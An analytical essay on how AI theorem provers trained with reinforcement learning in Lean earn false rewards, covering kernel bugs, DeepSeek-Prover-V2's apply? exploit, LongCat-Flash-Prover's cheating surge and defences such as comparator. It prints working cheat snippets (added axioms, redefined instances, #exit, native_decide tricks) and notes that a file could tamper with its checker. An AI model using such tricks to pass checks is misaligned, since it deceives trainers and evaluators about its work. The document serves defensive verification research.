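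In most of these cases, Rocq's command for listing a theorem's assumptions showed nothing wrong. It lists the axioms a proof uses, and a proof that exploits a kernel bug doesn't need any. Rocq also has a standalone checker, coqchk, which rereads compiled files. It rejects the file in the case described by VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking*, where the command misses an unsafe step. But coqchk doesn't catch everything. The developers keep a public list of critical bugs since version 8.0, and an older copy, from when Rocq was called Coq, includes an unfixed bug that affects both the kernel and coqchk.

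### Do independent kernels catch the bugs?

Lean's main defence against kernel bugs is to have other people write kernels that can recheck an exported proof, such as Chris Bailey's nanoda, written in Rust, and Carneiro's lean4lean. Two programmers working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, so if one kernel accepts an invalid proof, the other should reject it. The bugs of 2026 were a fairly demanding test of that argument.

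| Flaw in the official system | Fixed in | Protection from other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared hypothesis in an opaque declaration | 4.32.1 | comparator was unaffected |
| Unchecked phantom parameter (Collatz) | 4.32.2 | current nanoda did not have the flaw; lean4lean did |
| Equality cache | 4.34.0 | nanoda caught both exploits |
| Wrong default for "is this a proposition?" | 4.34.0 | nanoda accepted the bogus proof; developers believe lean4lean would not |
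| Overflowing reference counter | 4.34.0 | kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

The Collatz disproof passed both the official kernel and nanoda because of two unrelated bugs, though at first it looked like they shared one. The copy of nanoda that accepted it was a week old. When a proof extracted a component from a structured value, that version did not check that the proof named the right structure. Jeremy Chen had reported this flaw, and the fix was available before anyone reported the Lean bug. The disproof put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in a place the official kernel did not check.

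Two kernels can accept the same false proof without sharing a bug, provided that each has a bug and one proof can exploit both. The usual argument underestimates this risk because it considers only the chance that the kernels share a bug. Fooling both kernels is still harder than fooling one, since one proof often can't exploit two unrelated bugs, but a searcher who knows about both bugs can try to construct one that does.

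It is still unclear how Kumar's proof came to combine the two flaws. According to excerpts skybrian posted, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both flaws surfaced in the same weeks because models had become strong enough to find them. If he is right, holes in different kernels will tend to be found at around the same time, even when the holes are unrelated.

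De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, as long as users keep every checker up to date. That is fair for the Collatz case, but the wrong default for propositions seems to me more worrying, because the same bogus proof passed both the official kernel and nanoda without combining two different tricks. Checkers written by different authors can evidently share mistakes. One reason is that they can share code. Lean4lean's treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code, so it had the Collatz bug too.

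For each flaw in the table, though, at least one up-to-date alternative apparently protected against it. No single alternative was reliable for all of the flaws, which favours requiring several kernels to agree over picking the best one.

Lean's developers also run the Kernel Arena, a public site that tests many checkers on the same proofs, some of them deliberately false. One of the false proofs, *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, is based on the equality-cache flaw. Of the 18 programs listed, 12 rejected it, four accepted it, and two returned neither verdict. Two of the four acceptances are unsurprising because they came from an old version of the official kernel and a program that, judging by its name, only parses the file. The other two came from alternative checkers, rpylean and nyaya.

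The 12 rejections are probably not all independent, because the names of several checkers suggest that they descend from nanoda. Still, the test shows which programs have fixed a known flaw. It also suggests that running a second checker can take little time. On this small file, nanoda took 12 milliseconds and the official kernel took 53, although another checker took about two minutes.

### Smaller kernels and verified kernels

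Paulson discusses the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and that another could turn up tomorrow, but he objects to how much Lean and Rocq build into the kernel, which everyone has to trust.

Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light use a much simpler logic than Lean's. HOL Light's kernel is about 500 lines of code and has no built-in support for inductive types or recursive functions. When a user defines a type of trees, ordinary code outside the kernel constructs it from existing types, then proves its induction principle one inference at a time. A mistake in that code can make the construction fail or give the user the wrong type, but it cannot produce a proof of `False`, because the kernel still checks every step. Lean's kernel accepts the inductive type as a primitive and generates the induction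 principle itself, so a mistake there can make `False` provable.

Lean's record gives this argument some support, though less than the Collatz bug alone might suggest. Of the eight confirmed flaws, two were in the handling of nested inductive types, and the equality cache became dangerous when the kernel used it to generate an induction principle. The others involved undeclared hypotheses, universe levels and memory, among other things. A smaller kernel has less room for mistakes of this kind, but it still depends on a compiler and a runtime that other people wrote.

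The comparison between Lean and Rocq is better evidence for Paulson's view. Lean's elaborator translates recursive functions into uses of the induction principles, and the kernel checks the translation like any other term, so the kernel has no guard checker. Rocq's guard-checker bugs therefore have no counterpart among Lean's kernel bugs. Lean already follows Paulson's recommendation on this point, and this seems to have helped.

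Lean's defenders have two replies. A richer kernel can check a long calculation by running it, whereas HOL Light would have to justify each step by a rule of inference. Lean also keeps proof terms, which other kernels can recheck, so users don't have to rely on just one. After the Collatz bug, the Lean FRO promised to invest in hardening, testing and more independent implementations (Lean's notes for version 4.32.2, 2026). A system can have both a small kernel and several independent implementations of it. A simple logic makes another checker easier to write, so following Paulson's advice would strengthen the second reply, which is the stronger of the two.

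A more ambitious approach is to prove the kernel correct. Carneiro's larger aim with lean4lean is to verify the checker in Lean itself, against a mathematical description of Lean's logic. An attempt to prove the code for nested types correct would have failed at the missing check, because the code is incorrect without it. Copying the official code did not protect lean4lean from this error. However, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so the proof has to assume something that Lean cannot establish.

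The developers of Candle, a version of HOL Light, proved that it accepts only valid theorems of higher-order logic. They extended this guarantee to the machine code using CakeML, a compiler that has itself been proved correct. This covers mistakes in compilation and memory management, such as Lean's overflowing counter, that a proof about a checker's source code would miss. It still assumes that the hardware works. Candle checks proofs in HOL Light's logic and cannot take Lean's terms, so it offers little immediate help to someone who trains a model on Mathlib.

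### A rare bug under training

De Moura expects more exploits. After the Collatz case he wrote, in a comment that Brossard quotes, "This is going to keep happening." This is manageable for mathematicians, because almost nobody who formalizes a theorem wants to cheat, and the known bugs are nearly impossible to hit by accident. Reinforcement learning weakens both protections, because it rewards any proof the kernel accepts and involves so many attempts that a model is more likely to hit a bug by chance.

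Suppose each attempt had a one-in-ten-million chance of exploiting a bug. Over ten million independent attempts, the chance of at least one exploit would be about 63%. AlphaProof had some 80 million statements to train on, and with a single attempt at each, the chance would exceed 99.9%.

The effect of the first successful exploit on training matters more. If a proof of `False` is the only accepted proof in its group, GRPO reinforces it strongly, as it would any other lone success. A genuine proof of a hard theorem helps with a few related theorems, while a proof of `False` works unchanged on every theorem. It would earn reward even on theorems that the model could never otherwise prove, where no genuine proof would compete with it.

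The figure of one in ten million is an illustration, and it is surely far too high for a prover that writes ordinary tactic scripts. The exploits of 2026 relied on things like handcrafted declarations and many gigabytes of memory, and random variation on a proof about prime numbers won't produce an exploit like that. Forbidding metaprograms during training also removes the easiest way to send the kernel a malformed declaration.

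This reassurance weakens as models improve, however. People deliberately used Selsam's and Hulin's models to look for bugs, and the models found some. A model with the same skills might look for a bug during training if it had learned that the checker's weaknesses were worth studying. The chance that it would exploit one then depends on its ability and inclinations, and the bug's rarity in everyday use is little evidence of either. I know of no case in which a model learned to exploit a kernel bug during training, but these skills are so recent that this is only mildly reassuring.

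The damage from a kernel bug is also harder to undo in training than in mathematics. A mathematician can recheck saved proofs with the patched kernel and discard any that fail. A trainer can recheck accepted proofs too, but the false ones have already changed the model, so the trainer has to find the first false proof that was accepted and resume from a copy of the model saved before then.

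## How can a proof be accepted without proving the theorem?

Exploiting the kernel bugs of 2026 required handcrafted declarations or many gigabytes of memory. A prover can usually earn false rewards far more easily by exploiting a careless checking pipeline, even when the kernel is sound. The model outputs a Lean file, which can do more than state and prove theorems. It can also add definitions and assumptions, change notation, run programs and stop Lean from processing the rest of the file. The pipeline can therefore report a reward of 1 even though the kernel never accepted a proof of the intended statement.

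The appendix to *LongCat-Flash-Prover* illustrates many of these routes on one problem, B3 from the 2025 Putnam competition. Let S be a nonempty set of positive integers such that whenever n is in S, so is every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. The problem is to determine whether S must contain every positive integer. It must, and the formal statement asserts this. Most of the cheats take only a few lines and avoid the number theory that a real proof needs.

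### Assumptions slipped into the proof

The simplest way is to leave a step out. Lean compiles `theorem b : 2 = 3 := by sorry` with a warning and records that b depends on an axiom named `sorryAx`. Admitted goals like this have legitimate uses, and provers that plan a proof as a list of unproved lemmas rely on them. A pipeline therefore has to check that a file has no gaps as well as that it compiles. Searching the text for "sorry" isn't enough, because some tactics automatically admit a goal when they fail to prove it.

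An added axiom produces no warning. After the line `axiom cheat : False`, the term `cheat.elim` proves B3 or anything else. Lean's `#print axioms` command reveals the addition, but only if the pipeline runs it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the axiom can also come from the problem file rather than the model, and any prover can then cite it. Jason Rute recalled in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion Jiang (2025) started on the Lean community's chat, that his team's earlier prover, Graph2Tac, had run into an axiom of `False` that nobody had thought to check for.

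A ban on all new axioms can exclude legitimate ones. In long proofs, LongCat-Flash-Prover's search program replaces each proved lemma with an axiom that has the same statement, which keeps the model's input short. The program then has to distinguish these axioms from any that the model adds.

A contradictory variable is harder to spot. The line `variable (h : False)` declares a hypothesis that later theorems can share, and in recent versions of Lean `include h` adds it to all of them. Lean then proves "if False holds, B3 holds", which is true but worthless. The theorem's text hasn't changed, and the list of axioms looks normal. The extra hypothesis appears only in the full statement that the elaborator passes to the kernel.

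### A different theorem under the old name

A model can also keep the theorem's name and replace its claim:

`theorem putnam_2025_b3 : True ↔ True := by rfl`

A pipeline that looks only for the name will accept this. Comparing the text of the theorem with the original stops the trick, but the meaning of the text depends on what comes before it in the file. For instance, Lean looks up what "divides" means for natural numbers in a stored definition called an instance, and a file can supply its own:

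`local instance : Dvd ℕ := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩`

Under this definition every number divides every other. The text of B3 is unchanged, but S now contains every positive integer if it contains any, and the proof takes a few lines. Changing a definition that the problem relies on can also alter the claim without altering its text. If the problem file defined `year` as 2025 and used it in the statement, a model could redefine it as 15. The difference `year`ⁿ − 15ⁿ would then be 0, which every number divides. New notation and macros can also change how Lean interprets a symbol in the claim.

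In each of these cases, the kernel receives a statement that uses the new definitions. Comparing that statement with the original, both in the kernel's language, would therefore reveal a change that comparing the text misses.

### Theorems that never reach the kernel

The command `#exit` makes Lean ignore the rest of the file. If a model writes it just above the theorem, Lean reports no errors because it never reads the proof, and a script that searches the file for the theorem still finds it.

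Lean's `unsafe` keyword is for code that programmers want to run but don't need to reason about. It allows circular definitions. One of the LongCat examples "proves" B3 with a function that calls B3. Lean doesn't let ordinary theorems use unsafe definitions, but a pipeline that checks only whether something with the right name compiled won't distinguish an unsafe definition from a theorem.

Deming Xu, a participant in Jiang's thread, raised the possibility that a file could even use metaprograms to tamper with the checking program and make it always report success, since Lean code can run operating-system commands.

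### Trusting the compiler

Some theorems can be proved by calculation, such as the claim that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have three divisors. The tactic `decide` makes the kernel do the calculation, which can be very slow. The tactic `native_decide` compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and adds the answer as an axiom. Accepting the proof then requires trusting the compiler and runtime as well as the kernel.

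It also includes every place where the compiled code differs from the definition it stands for. Programmers can create such differences on purpose with the `implemented_by` annotation, which attaches faster code to a function without Lean checking that the two agree. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that these annotations and compiler bugs have both led to proofs of `False`.

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines by using an accidental difference between a function's definition and its compiled code. The function extracts part of a string. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, it should return the empty string by definition, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the extracted part was empty, while `native_decide` proved that it contained a phrase.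 Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. All stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the flaw. The developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report, and the definition and compiled code agreed five days after the report.

`#print axioms` exposes this proof because it lists an axiom from `native_decide` next to Lean's standard three. But some proofs use `native_decide` honestly, and it is difficult to decide how to treat them. GasStationManager (2025), a pseudonymous chat user, reported in *A more robust RL pipeline?* that 11 of Kimina-Prover's published solutions to miniF2F relied on `native_decide`. One of them used it to count the elements of a small set. A sample sketch from LongCat-Flash-Prover uses it to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24.

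Forbidding `native_decide` would reject these proofs along with the fraudulent ones. That seems acceptable for training, because a model can learn another way to count a small set. A trainer who allows the tactic has to trust that millions of attempts won't turn up a case where the compiler is wrong.

### Counterparts in Isabelle

Isabelle also has `sorry`, and its `axiomatization` command adds axioms. Users can redefine notation too, so comparing the text of two theorems is no safer in Isabelle than in Lean.

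Isabelle also has oracles, pieces of code that can create theorems without using the rules of inference. Isabelle's `sorry` works through an oracle, and so does the proof method `eval`, which runs compiled code much as `native_decide` does. Isabelle records which oracles each theorem depends on, and the command `thm_oracles` lists them. These records are important because Isabelle ordinarily keeps no proof term to recheck. A pipeline has to check for added axioms separately.

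### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the `apply?` tactic

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained two provers, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Both received a binary reward, and the tests used Lean 4.9.0, from the previous summer. Huajian Xin, a co-author, said on the chat that the checker for the preceding model, V1.5, had relied on Lean's warning messages, and that he expected V2's checker to do the same.

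The two provers found a case in which the warning was missing. The tactic `apply?` is a search aid for human users. It looks through the library for lemmas that might fit the current goal and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, `apply?` admits it so that the user can carry on, and Lean normally warns that the theorem contains a gap. Thomas Zhu, who traced the flaw, reduced it to one line:

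`theorem f : False := by have := Type*; apply?`

`Type*` leaves a universe level undetermined, which should cause an error at the end of the proof. In Lean 4.9.0, the gap left by `apply?` suppressed that error, and the warning about the gap disappeared as well. Lean therefore printed no error or warning, and it did not add f to its library. A pipeline that accepts any proof without errors or warnings would count f as proved. Running `#print axioms` on f would have revealed the problem, because Lean would have reported that no theorem f existed. A program that rechecks every theorem in the library would have missed it, since f wasn't there.

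The paper came up on the chat on 30 April 2025, and the first reactions were admiring. The next day Wang Jingting, who had been running the smaller model on his own machine, noticed that both proofs in the paper's Appendix B used `apply?` and seemed to do nothing else of substance. Rute agreed that the proof looked wrong, since it ignored most of the theorem's assumptions. Within hours, another team's checking server marked the first proof as incomplete. Pietro Monticone then found a similar proof among the released solutions to miniF2F. Finding the cause took until the following day, partly because several people first suspected the program that passes files to Lean. Zhu then reproduced the flaw in Lean itself.

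Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three false proofs, one for miniF2F and two by the 7B model for PutnamBench. The miniF2F problem is in the validation half, so the reported 88.9% on the test half did not change. The released solutions match the larger model's test score exactly, which suggests that the larger model wrote the false miniF2F proof and that both models used the flaw. DeepSeek also trained on the validation problems, so this proof may have been rewarded during training.

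It was still unknown how many of the PutnamBench proofs were false. DeepSeek had not yet published its solutions, but it had sent them to George Tsoukalas, who handles entries to the benchmark's leaderboard. He expected to need some time to verify them all. Rute was suspicious of the remaining proofs because DeepSeek's paper said that the smaller model often combined `apply?` with `Cardinal.toNat`. This function converts the size of a set into a natural number and, like `Type*`, can leave a universe level undetermined. The first version of the paper had apparently presented the combination as a skill the model discovered in training. According to *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026), DeepSeek's report describes it as exploiting a bug. A July 2025 copy of the paper still lists 49 PutnamBench problems as solved by the larger model.

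Accounts differ on which versions of Lean had the flaw. One participant in the thread could reproduce it only up to version 4.12.0, while Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it affected versions before 4.20.0. They may have grouped it with a separate fault that Zhu found in version 4.19, where `#print axioms` could report that a theorem with a gap in its proof depended on no axioms.

### The surge at step 80

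Three false proofs among hundreds would not show up on a training curve. But when Meituan trained *LongCat-Flash-Prover* with reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that passed jumped abruptly around step 80, which led the developers to investigate.

Their pipeline compiled each file and compared the target theorem with the original. The model could edit everything else in the file. Long proofs usually need some of that freedom for helper lemmas and definitions, but the model had used it to cheat. The developers sorted the cheats into nine patterns: altered theorems, `#exit`, added axioms, macros and other metaprogramming, unsafe definitions, contradictory variables, redefined concepts, local instances and altered prerequisites. They wrote a parser that compares the structure of the whole file with the original problem, added it to the reward, and restarted training from step 80.

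They then had a model from each run write proofs for 1,024 training cases and applied the three checks in turn:

| Proofs that passed | Original run, step 100 | Repaired run, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| and comparison of the target theorem | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| and the structural check | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

Comparing the theorem removed only four of the original run's proofs, while the structural check removed 713. The previous section described a hypothetical proof of `False` that would earn rewards on every theorem, and this run came close to that without a kernel bug. A strict check can reject harmless definitions, so some of the 713 proofs may have been valid, but probably too few to change the conclusion.

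The repaired model produced 499 valid proofs, against 286 for the other model. The other model may still have been able to prove theorems but stopped trying where a shortcut worked. Cheating on this scale would also have deprived it of useful feedback. If a model passes 97.9% of the time on every theorem, about 84% of groups of eight attempts are all passes, and under GRPO the model learns nothing from those groups.

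The repair was also incomplete, as the structural check still rejected 203 of the repaired model's 1,024 proofs, about one in five. The developers had restarted from roughly the point where the surge began, so the model may have retained some of the earlier behavior. Restarting from an earlier copy might have been safer.

### A trained habit under a different search

The DeepSeek exploit appeared again in August 2026, when Vamshi and Yang tested how much a better search could improve an existing prover's results without any training. Their program builds a tree of proof plans in ordinary language. For each plan, the prover writes several Lean proofs, and the plan's score combines the share that compile with a critic model's rating. The search then returns to plans with high scores. The program uses Lean only for scoring and never shows its error messages to the prover.

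The search seemed to work extremely well for DeepSeek's 7B model on PutnamBench's 659 problems. The researchers then ran `#print axioms` on every proof that compiled and removed those that depended on an admitted goal.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
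| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

For independently sampled proofs, four times as many attempts added one genuine solution and four false ones. Without the audit, all five would have counted as solutions, and the extra computation would have looked more useful than it was. The search still beats independent sampling after the audit, but by a smaller margin.

Vamshi and Yang don't blame the search for the false proofs, and the results support this. The share of proofs that are false is 31% to 44% in all four rows, and it is nearly the same for both methods at 128 attempts. The search found more valid proofs as well as more false ones. But when the exploit compiles on a plan, that plan gets a higher score, and the search then spends more of its budget on it. A false reward can therefore misdirect a search even when the model's weights never change.

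These experiments used Lean 4.15.0, which had a milder form of the problem. In a test Kim Morrison described on the chat, 4.15.0 kept the false theorem and recorded the gap in its proof, whereas 4.9.0 dropped the theorem. The false proofs probably got through because the pipeline scanned the source text for "sorry" without using Lean to check what the theorem depended on.

The paper calls for "kernel-level" auditing, although its own audit only lists the axioms that Lean reports. That was enough here, but the fault in Lean 4.19 shows that such a list can be wrong. The paper also recommends auditing models whose solve counts rise anomalously under search. DeepSeek's published proofs would not have triggered such an audit, and a reader found the problem only because two of the proofs happened to be in an appendix.

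### How easily provers learn these routes

DeepSeek's training helps explain how a model can come to regularly use a trick it first found by chance. Each iteration used 256 theorems with 32 proof attempts at each, or 8,192 in total, so a trick that appears in one attempt in 8,000 would turn up about once per iteration. If it produces the only accepted proof in its group of 32, that proof's advantage under GRPO is √31, or about 5.6, roughly twice that of a lone success in a group of eight.

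Ammanamanchi and colleagues overstate the evidence when they conclude that provers trained this way "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Xin had not noticed `apply?` in any of the proofs from V1.5, although DeepSeek used the same version of Lean for both models. Vamshi and Yang found no false proofs among the successes of two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7B version of Kimina-Prover. The DeepSeek model's exploit also never succeeded on their two physics benchmarks. A loophole that requires an unusual construction may stay unused for a long time, because the model first has to find it by chance. But `sorry`, `axiom` and `apply?` are ordinary parts of Lean, and pipeline designers should assume that a model will try them.

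None of this settles whether the models were trying to deceive anyone, but the false miniF2F proof looks more like confusion. The problem is to show that n nonnegative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least n. The model sensibly planned to use the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but wrote `apply?` where it should have proved that inequality. It had also written the exponent 1/m with whole-number division, as Zhu pointed out, and this rounds down to 0 when m is 2 or more. That turned the step into the claim that the average of any m nonnegative numbers is at least 1. No legitimate tactic could have proved this, because it is false when the numbers are all 0.

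The PutnamBench proofs are harder to explain as honest mistakes. Zhu first thought the combination of flaws was a coincidence, but after seeing the 7B model use `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue", he came to think it had discovered the bug. Yet reinforcement learning would produce the same pattern without any understanding of the checker, because the model will write `Cardinal.toNat` more often if proofs that contain it pass more often. Rute remarked in GasStationManager's thread that nobody there had seen the model's reasoning, which might have treated the step as legitimate.

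The LongCat examples are no better evidence of intent. One contains a comment about "secretly" changing the theorem, but the developers present the code as a demonstration of each pattern, so the comment can't be read as the model's own account of what it was doing.

The difference would matter most after the checker is repaired. A habit of cheating should fade once it stops earning rewards, and cheating did become much rarer in LongCat's run with the repaired checker. A model that reasoned about the checker could instead look for another flaw to exploit.

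## How can the checking be made strict enough for training?

Most of the tricks described so far worked because the model's file could influence how Lean read the theorem or what Lean reported about it. A stricter pipeline keeps the reference statement and the final verdict out of the file's reach. Comparator, which the Lean FRO originally built for the AIMO series of AI mathematics competitions, does this. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, sets out the procedure:

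1. The trainer writes the reference statement in a file called the challenge, with `sorry` where the proof should be. The model cannot edit this file.
2. Comparator compiles the model's file, the solution, in a sandbox that limits what the file can do to the rest of the machine.
3. Another program, lean4export, writes the compiled declarations out as plain text, also inside a sandbox.
4. Comparator reads this text and compares the solution's theorem with the challenge's, along with every definition that the statement uses directly or indirectly.
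5. It rejects the proof if it depends on any axiom that the trainer has not permitted.
6. It sends the exported proof through Lean's kernel again and, if the trainer wants, through the independent kernel nanoda.

The B3 submission that redefined "divides" fails at step 4 because its exported statement uses the model's definition, while the challenge uses Lean's. A submission with a contradictory `variable` fails at the same step because the variable appears in its exported statement as an extra hypothesis. Step 4 catches both tricks even if the trainer didn't foresee them.

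The sandbox is necessary because a Lean file can run programs while it compiles. This also makes it unsafe to compile the solution beforehand on the same machine, since the solution could rewrite the challenge so that comparator checks for an easier theorem. Reservoir's *lean eval*, the page for a set of benchmark problems that use comparator, describes a further precaution in which solvers write their proofs in separate files, and a fixed file that they should not edit connects those proofs to the challenge.

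The comparison in step 4 is syntactic, so two statements that mean the same thing can still fail to match. In *FRO's new verifier*, a chat thread that Rute (2025) started, Joseph Myers pointed out that this can happen when the two files import different parts of Mathlib. Giving both files the same imports should avoid most of these false rejections. Axiom's *verify proof* describes the company's more lenient check, which by default accepts statements that are definitionally equal. This roughly means that Lean can compute both to the same form.

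Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof need more care. Suppose the challenge leaves a proposition called `answer` blank and asks for a proof that the Riemann Hypothesis holds if and only if `answer` does. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a model can define `answer` as the Riemann Hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one line. Comparator accepts this, so its documentation requires another check, possibly by a person. For answers with one standard form, such as a number, Myers suggested a simpler remedy in which the trainer puts the answer in the challenge used for checking and tells the solver which form to use.

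### What the simpler tools leave open

lean4checker was one of Comparator's two predecessors. In 2023, Jannis Limperg used a metaprogram to create a proof of `False` that `#print axioms` did not expose. Niels Voss compiled a history of such discussions in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, another thread that Rute (2025) started, and he believes Limperg's proof inspired lean4checker. The tool rechecks the declarations in a compiled file with the kernel, which catches theorems that a metaprogram added without a check. With `--fresh`, it also rechecks the imported libraries. But it has no reference statement, so it can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

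GasStationManager's SafeVerify adds the comparison. It looks for each theorem from a compiled reference file in the compiled submission and permits only Lean's three standard axioms. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify* page, the tool does not replay imported libraries, protect the machine during compilation or check for annotations such as `implemented_by`.

Both lean4checker and SafeVerify load Lean's compiled files directly, which is a weakness because those files contain memory addresses that the loading program follows without checking. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) showed that a malformed declaration could get a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem past both tools, though not past comparator. GasStationManager blocked this exploit in SafeVerify within six hours. Henrik Böving, who wrote comparator, replied that similar attacks are almost certainly possible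 on any checker that loads these files, which is why comparator reads exported text instead.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends comparator only for high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes. Training belongs in that group because it also rewards every accepted proof. The table compares the tools, each run on its own.

| Failure | Compiling without errors | `#print axioms` | lean4checker | SafeVerify | comparator |
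|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted goal | usually a warning | caught | missed | caught | caught |
| Added axiom | missed | caught | missed | caught | caught |
| Theorem absent from the compiled file | missed | caught if the pipeline requires a result | missed | caught | caught |
| Changed statement or definition | missed | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Theorem added without a kernel check | missed | missed | caught | caught | caught |
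| Misuse of `native_decide` | missed | axiom listed | cannot check | rejected | rejected unless permitted |
| Malformed compiled file | missed | missed | missed | one route blocked | caught in the known case |
| Attack on the machine during compilation | missed | missed | missed | missed | blocked if the sandbox holds |
| Kernel bug | missed | missed | missed | missed | caught if nanoda is on and rejects the proof |
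| Misformalized statement | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed |

The condition on `#print axioms` in the third row matters because of `#exit`. If a pipeline appends `#print axioms` to a file that contains `#exit`, Lean never runs the appended command, and a carelessly written script could treat the missing output as a clean result.

Comparator's sandbox can also fail. The tool's page on Reservoir gives a workaround for a known vulnerability that Linux 7.1 is due to fix.

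### Would comparator have caught the `apply?` proofs?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call comparator an important step but list the `apply?` flaw among the problems it does not address, because the flaw "operated below the tactic layer". However, comparator's design suggests that it does address this flaw. Lean 4.9.0 dropped the false theorem from the compiled file, so comparator has no theorem of that name to match with the challenge.

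The documentation alone doesn't quite settle the question, because its guarantee covers "all theorems in Solution" that the trainer has listed. Read literally, that leaves out a listed theorem that is missing from Solution. But Rute had asked about almost exactly this case, in which Lean crashes and, as a result, a theorem never reaches the library. Böving answered that comparator works from the compiled output and does not accept anything that isn't in it.

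Comparator would reject the milder form of the flaw in Lean 4.15.0 at step 5, because `sorryAx` is not a permitted axiom. So comparator should catch both forms, although this follows from its design and not from a test on DeepSeek's proofs. GasStationManager made a version of SafeVerify for Lean 4.9.0 to check DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions. It has a specific error for a theorem that is missing from the submission.

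### Filtering the source text

LongCat's structural check examines the source file instead of the exported terms. A source filter has to recognise each trick for changing the theorem. Another checker listed on Reservoir, for example, bans local instances and local notation by default, although a legitimate proof may use local notation to keep its lemmas readable. Comparing exported statements allows such notation, because notation used only inside a proof does not change the theorem. The comparison also catches new ways of changing the theorem that a filter does not yet list.

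Source filters are still useful because they can reject a file before any of the model's code runs, and they can find `implemented_by`, which SafeVerify does not check for. It makes sense to use the filter to ban features that a prover doesn't need, such as metaprograms, and to check the exported terms to determine whether the model proved the theorem. Meituan's filter had to do both jobs, which probably made it stricter with legitimate proofs than necessary.

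The problem files need rules too. If a file states an unsolved theorem with `sorry`, Lean adds the theorem to the library, and a later proof can cite it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which checks that a statement makes sense but does not add it. The model still has to submit an ordinary theorem, which can use any tactic the pipeline permits. Their claim that `proof_wanted` prevents the use of `native_decide` is therefore true only of the placeholder.

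Comparator needs a real theorem in its challenge, so a trainer who stores problems with `proof_wanted` has to convert them first to theorems with `sorry` as the proof. This is safe because any solution that cites the unproved theorem depends on `sorryAx` and fails the axiom check. `proof_wanted` is therefore most useful in pipelines that don't check axioms.

The same researchers want to ban axioms from problem files. Their automatic checks flagged 199 uses of `axiom` or `sorry` as unsound in ProverBench, DeepSeek's benchmark of 325 problems, and none in the other four benchmarks. A fixed list of permitted axioms would catch these uses, which a pipeline would miss if it instead compared a submission's axioms with those already in the problem file.

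They also ask benchmark authors to state which version of Lean and Mathlib a dataset needs, since a statement can stop compiling or change its meaning when the library changes. Fixing the version makes results reproducible, but it also preserves old bugs, such as the `apply?` flaw in DeepSeek's copy of Lean. Trainers should therefore fix the version during each experiment and switch to a patched version before starting the next. According to Reservoir, Lean eval also fixes the exact versions of its sandbox, exporter and comparator.

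### The cost of checking every proof

Böving did not design comparator for training. In October 2025 he reported that it took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a new proof about an Erdős problem, because it also rechecks material from Mathlib. He guessed that training would need a check that takes about a second or less. Limperg explained in Rute's thread that the delay wastes computing capacity, because the graphics processors that run the model sit idle while Lean checks each batch.

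The total checking time depends on how many proofs need the strict check. At 20 seconds each, the 8,192 attempts in one of DeepSeek's training iterations would take about 46 core-hours, or nearly 11 minutes on 256 cores. But Rute noted that only proofs that compile need the strict check. If a quarter of the attempts compile, 256 cores could finish in under three minutes. Strictly checking every accepted proof therefore seems possible, though it would take a lot of compute. These figures are rough, and harder proofs may take much longer. A trainer could also have the model write the next batch while the checks run, but the rewards would then be slightly out of date.

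Much of the time in an ordinary check goes to starting Lean and loading Mathlib. Kimina Lean Server, which Vamshi and Yang used, avoids this by keeping a pool of Lean processes running, and it can handle many proofs at once. A training program sends it complete proofs, and it reports whether they compiled, what errors occurred and whether they used `sorry`. The false proofs in Vamshi and Yang's experiments passed the server's check, so the trainer has to add stricter checks.

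Another shortcut is to treat theorems from a trusted copy of Mathlib as axioms, so that the kernel checks only the new proof. Böving described this method but did not want to offer it as a fast mode in comparator, because people could no longer tell what "comparator accepted it" meant. Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name. Rute agreed that the official tool should remain the final judge, but warned that trainers without a good fast checker would unknowingly teach models to exploit Lean's front end. Axiom offers both kinds of check. Axiom's *comparator* describes its version of the tool as "slower, more thorough" than the ordinary service. The tool supports only Lean 4.21.0 there, so code written for other Lean versions may fail even if the mathematics is correct.

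Time limits also reject valid proofs. The 15-second limit in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* is shorter than the time comparator needed for that Erdős problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have three divisors passed the checkers, but GasStationManager noted that it needed a lot of computation and memory. Under a tight limit, the proof would earn a reward of 0. If another attempt in its group passed, GRPO would then make the valid proof less likely.

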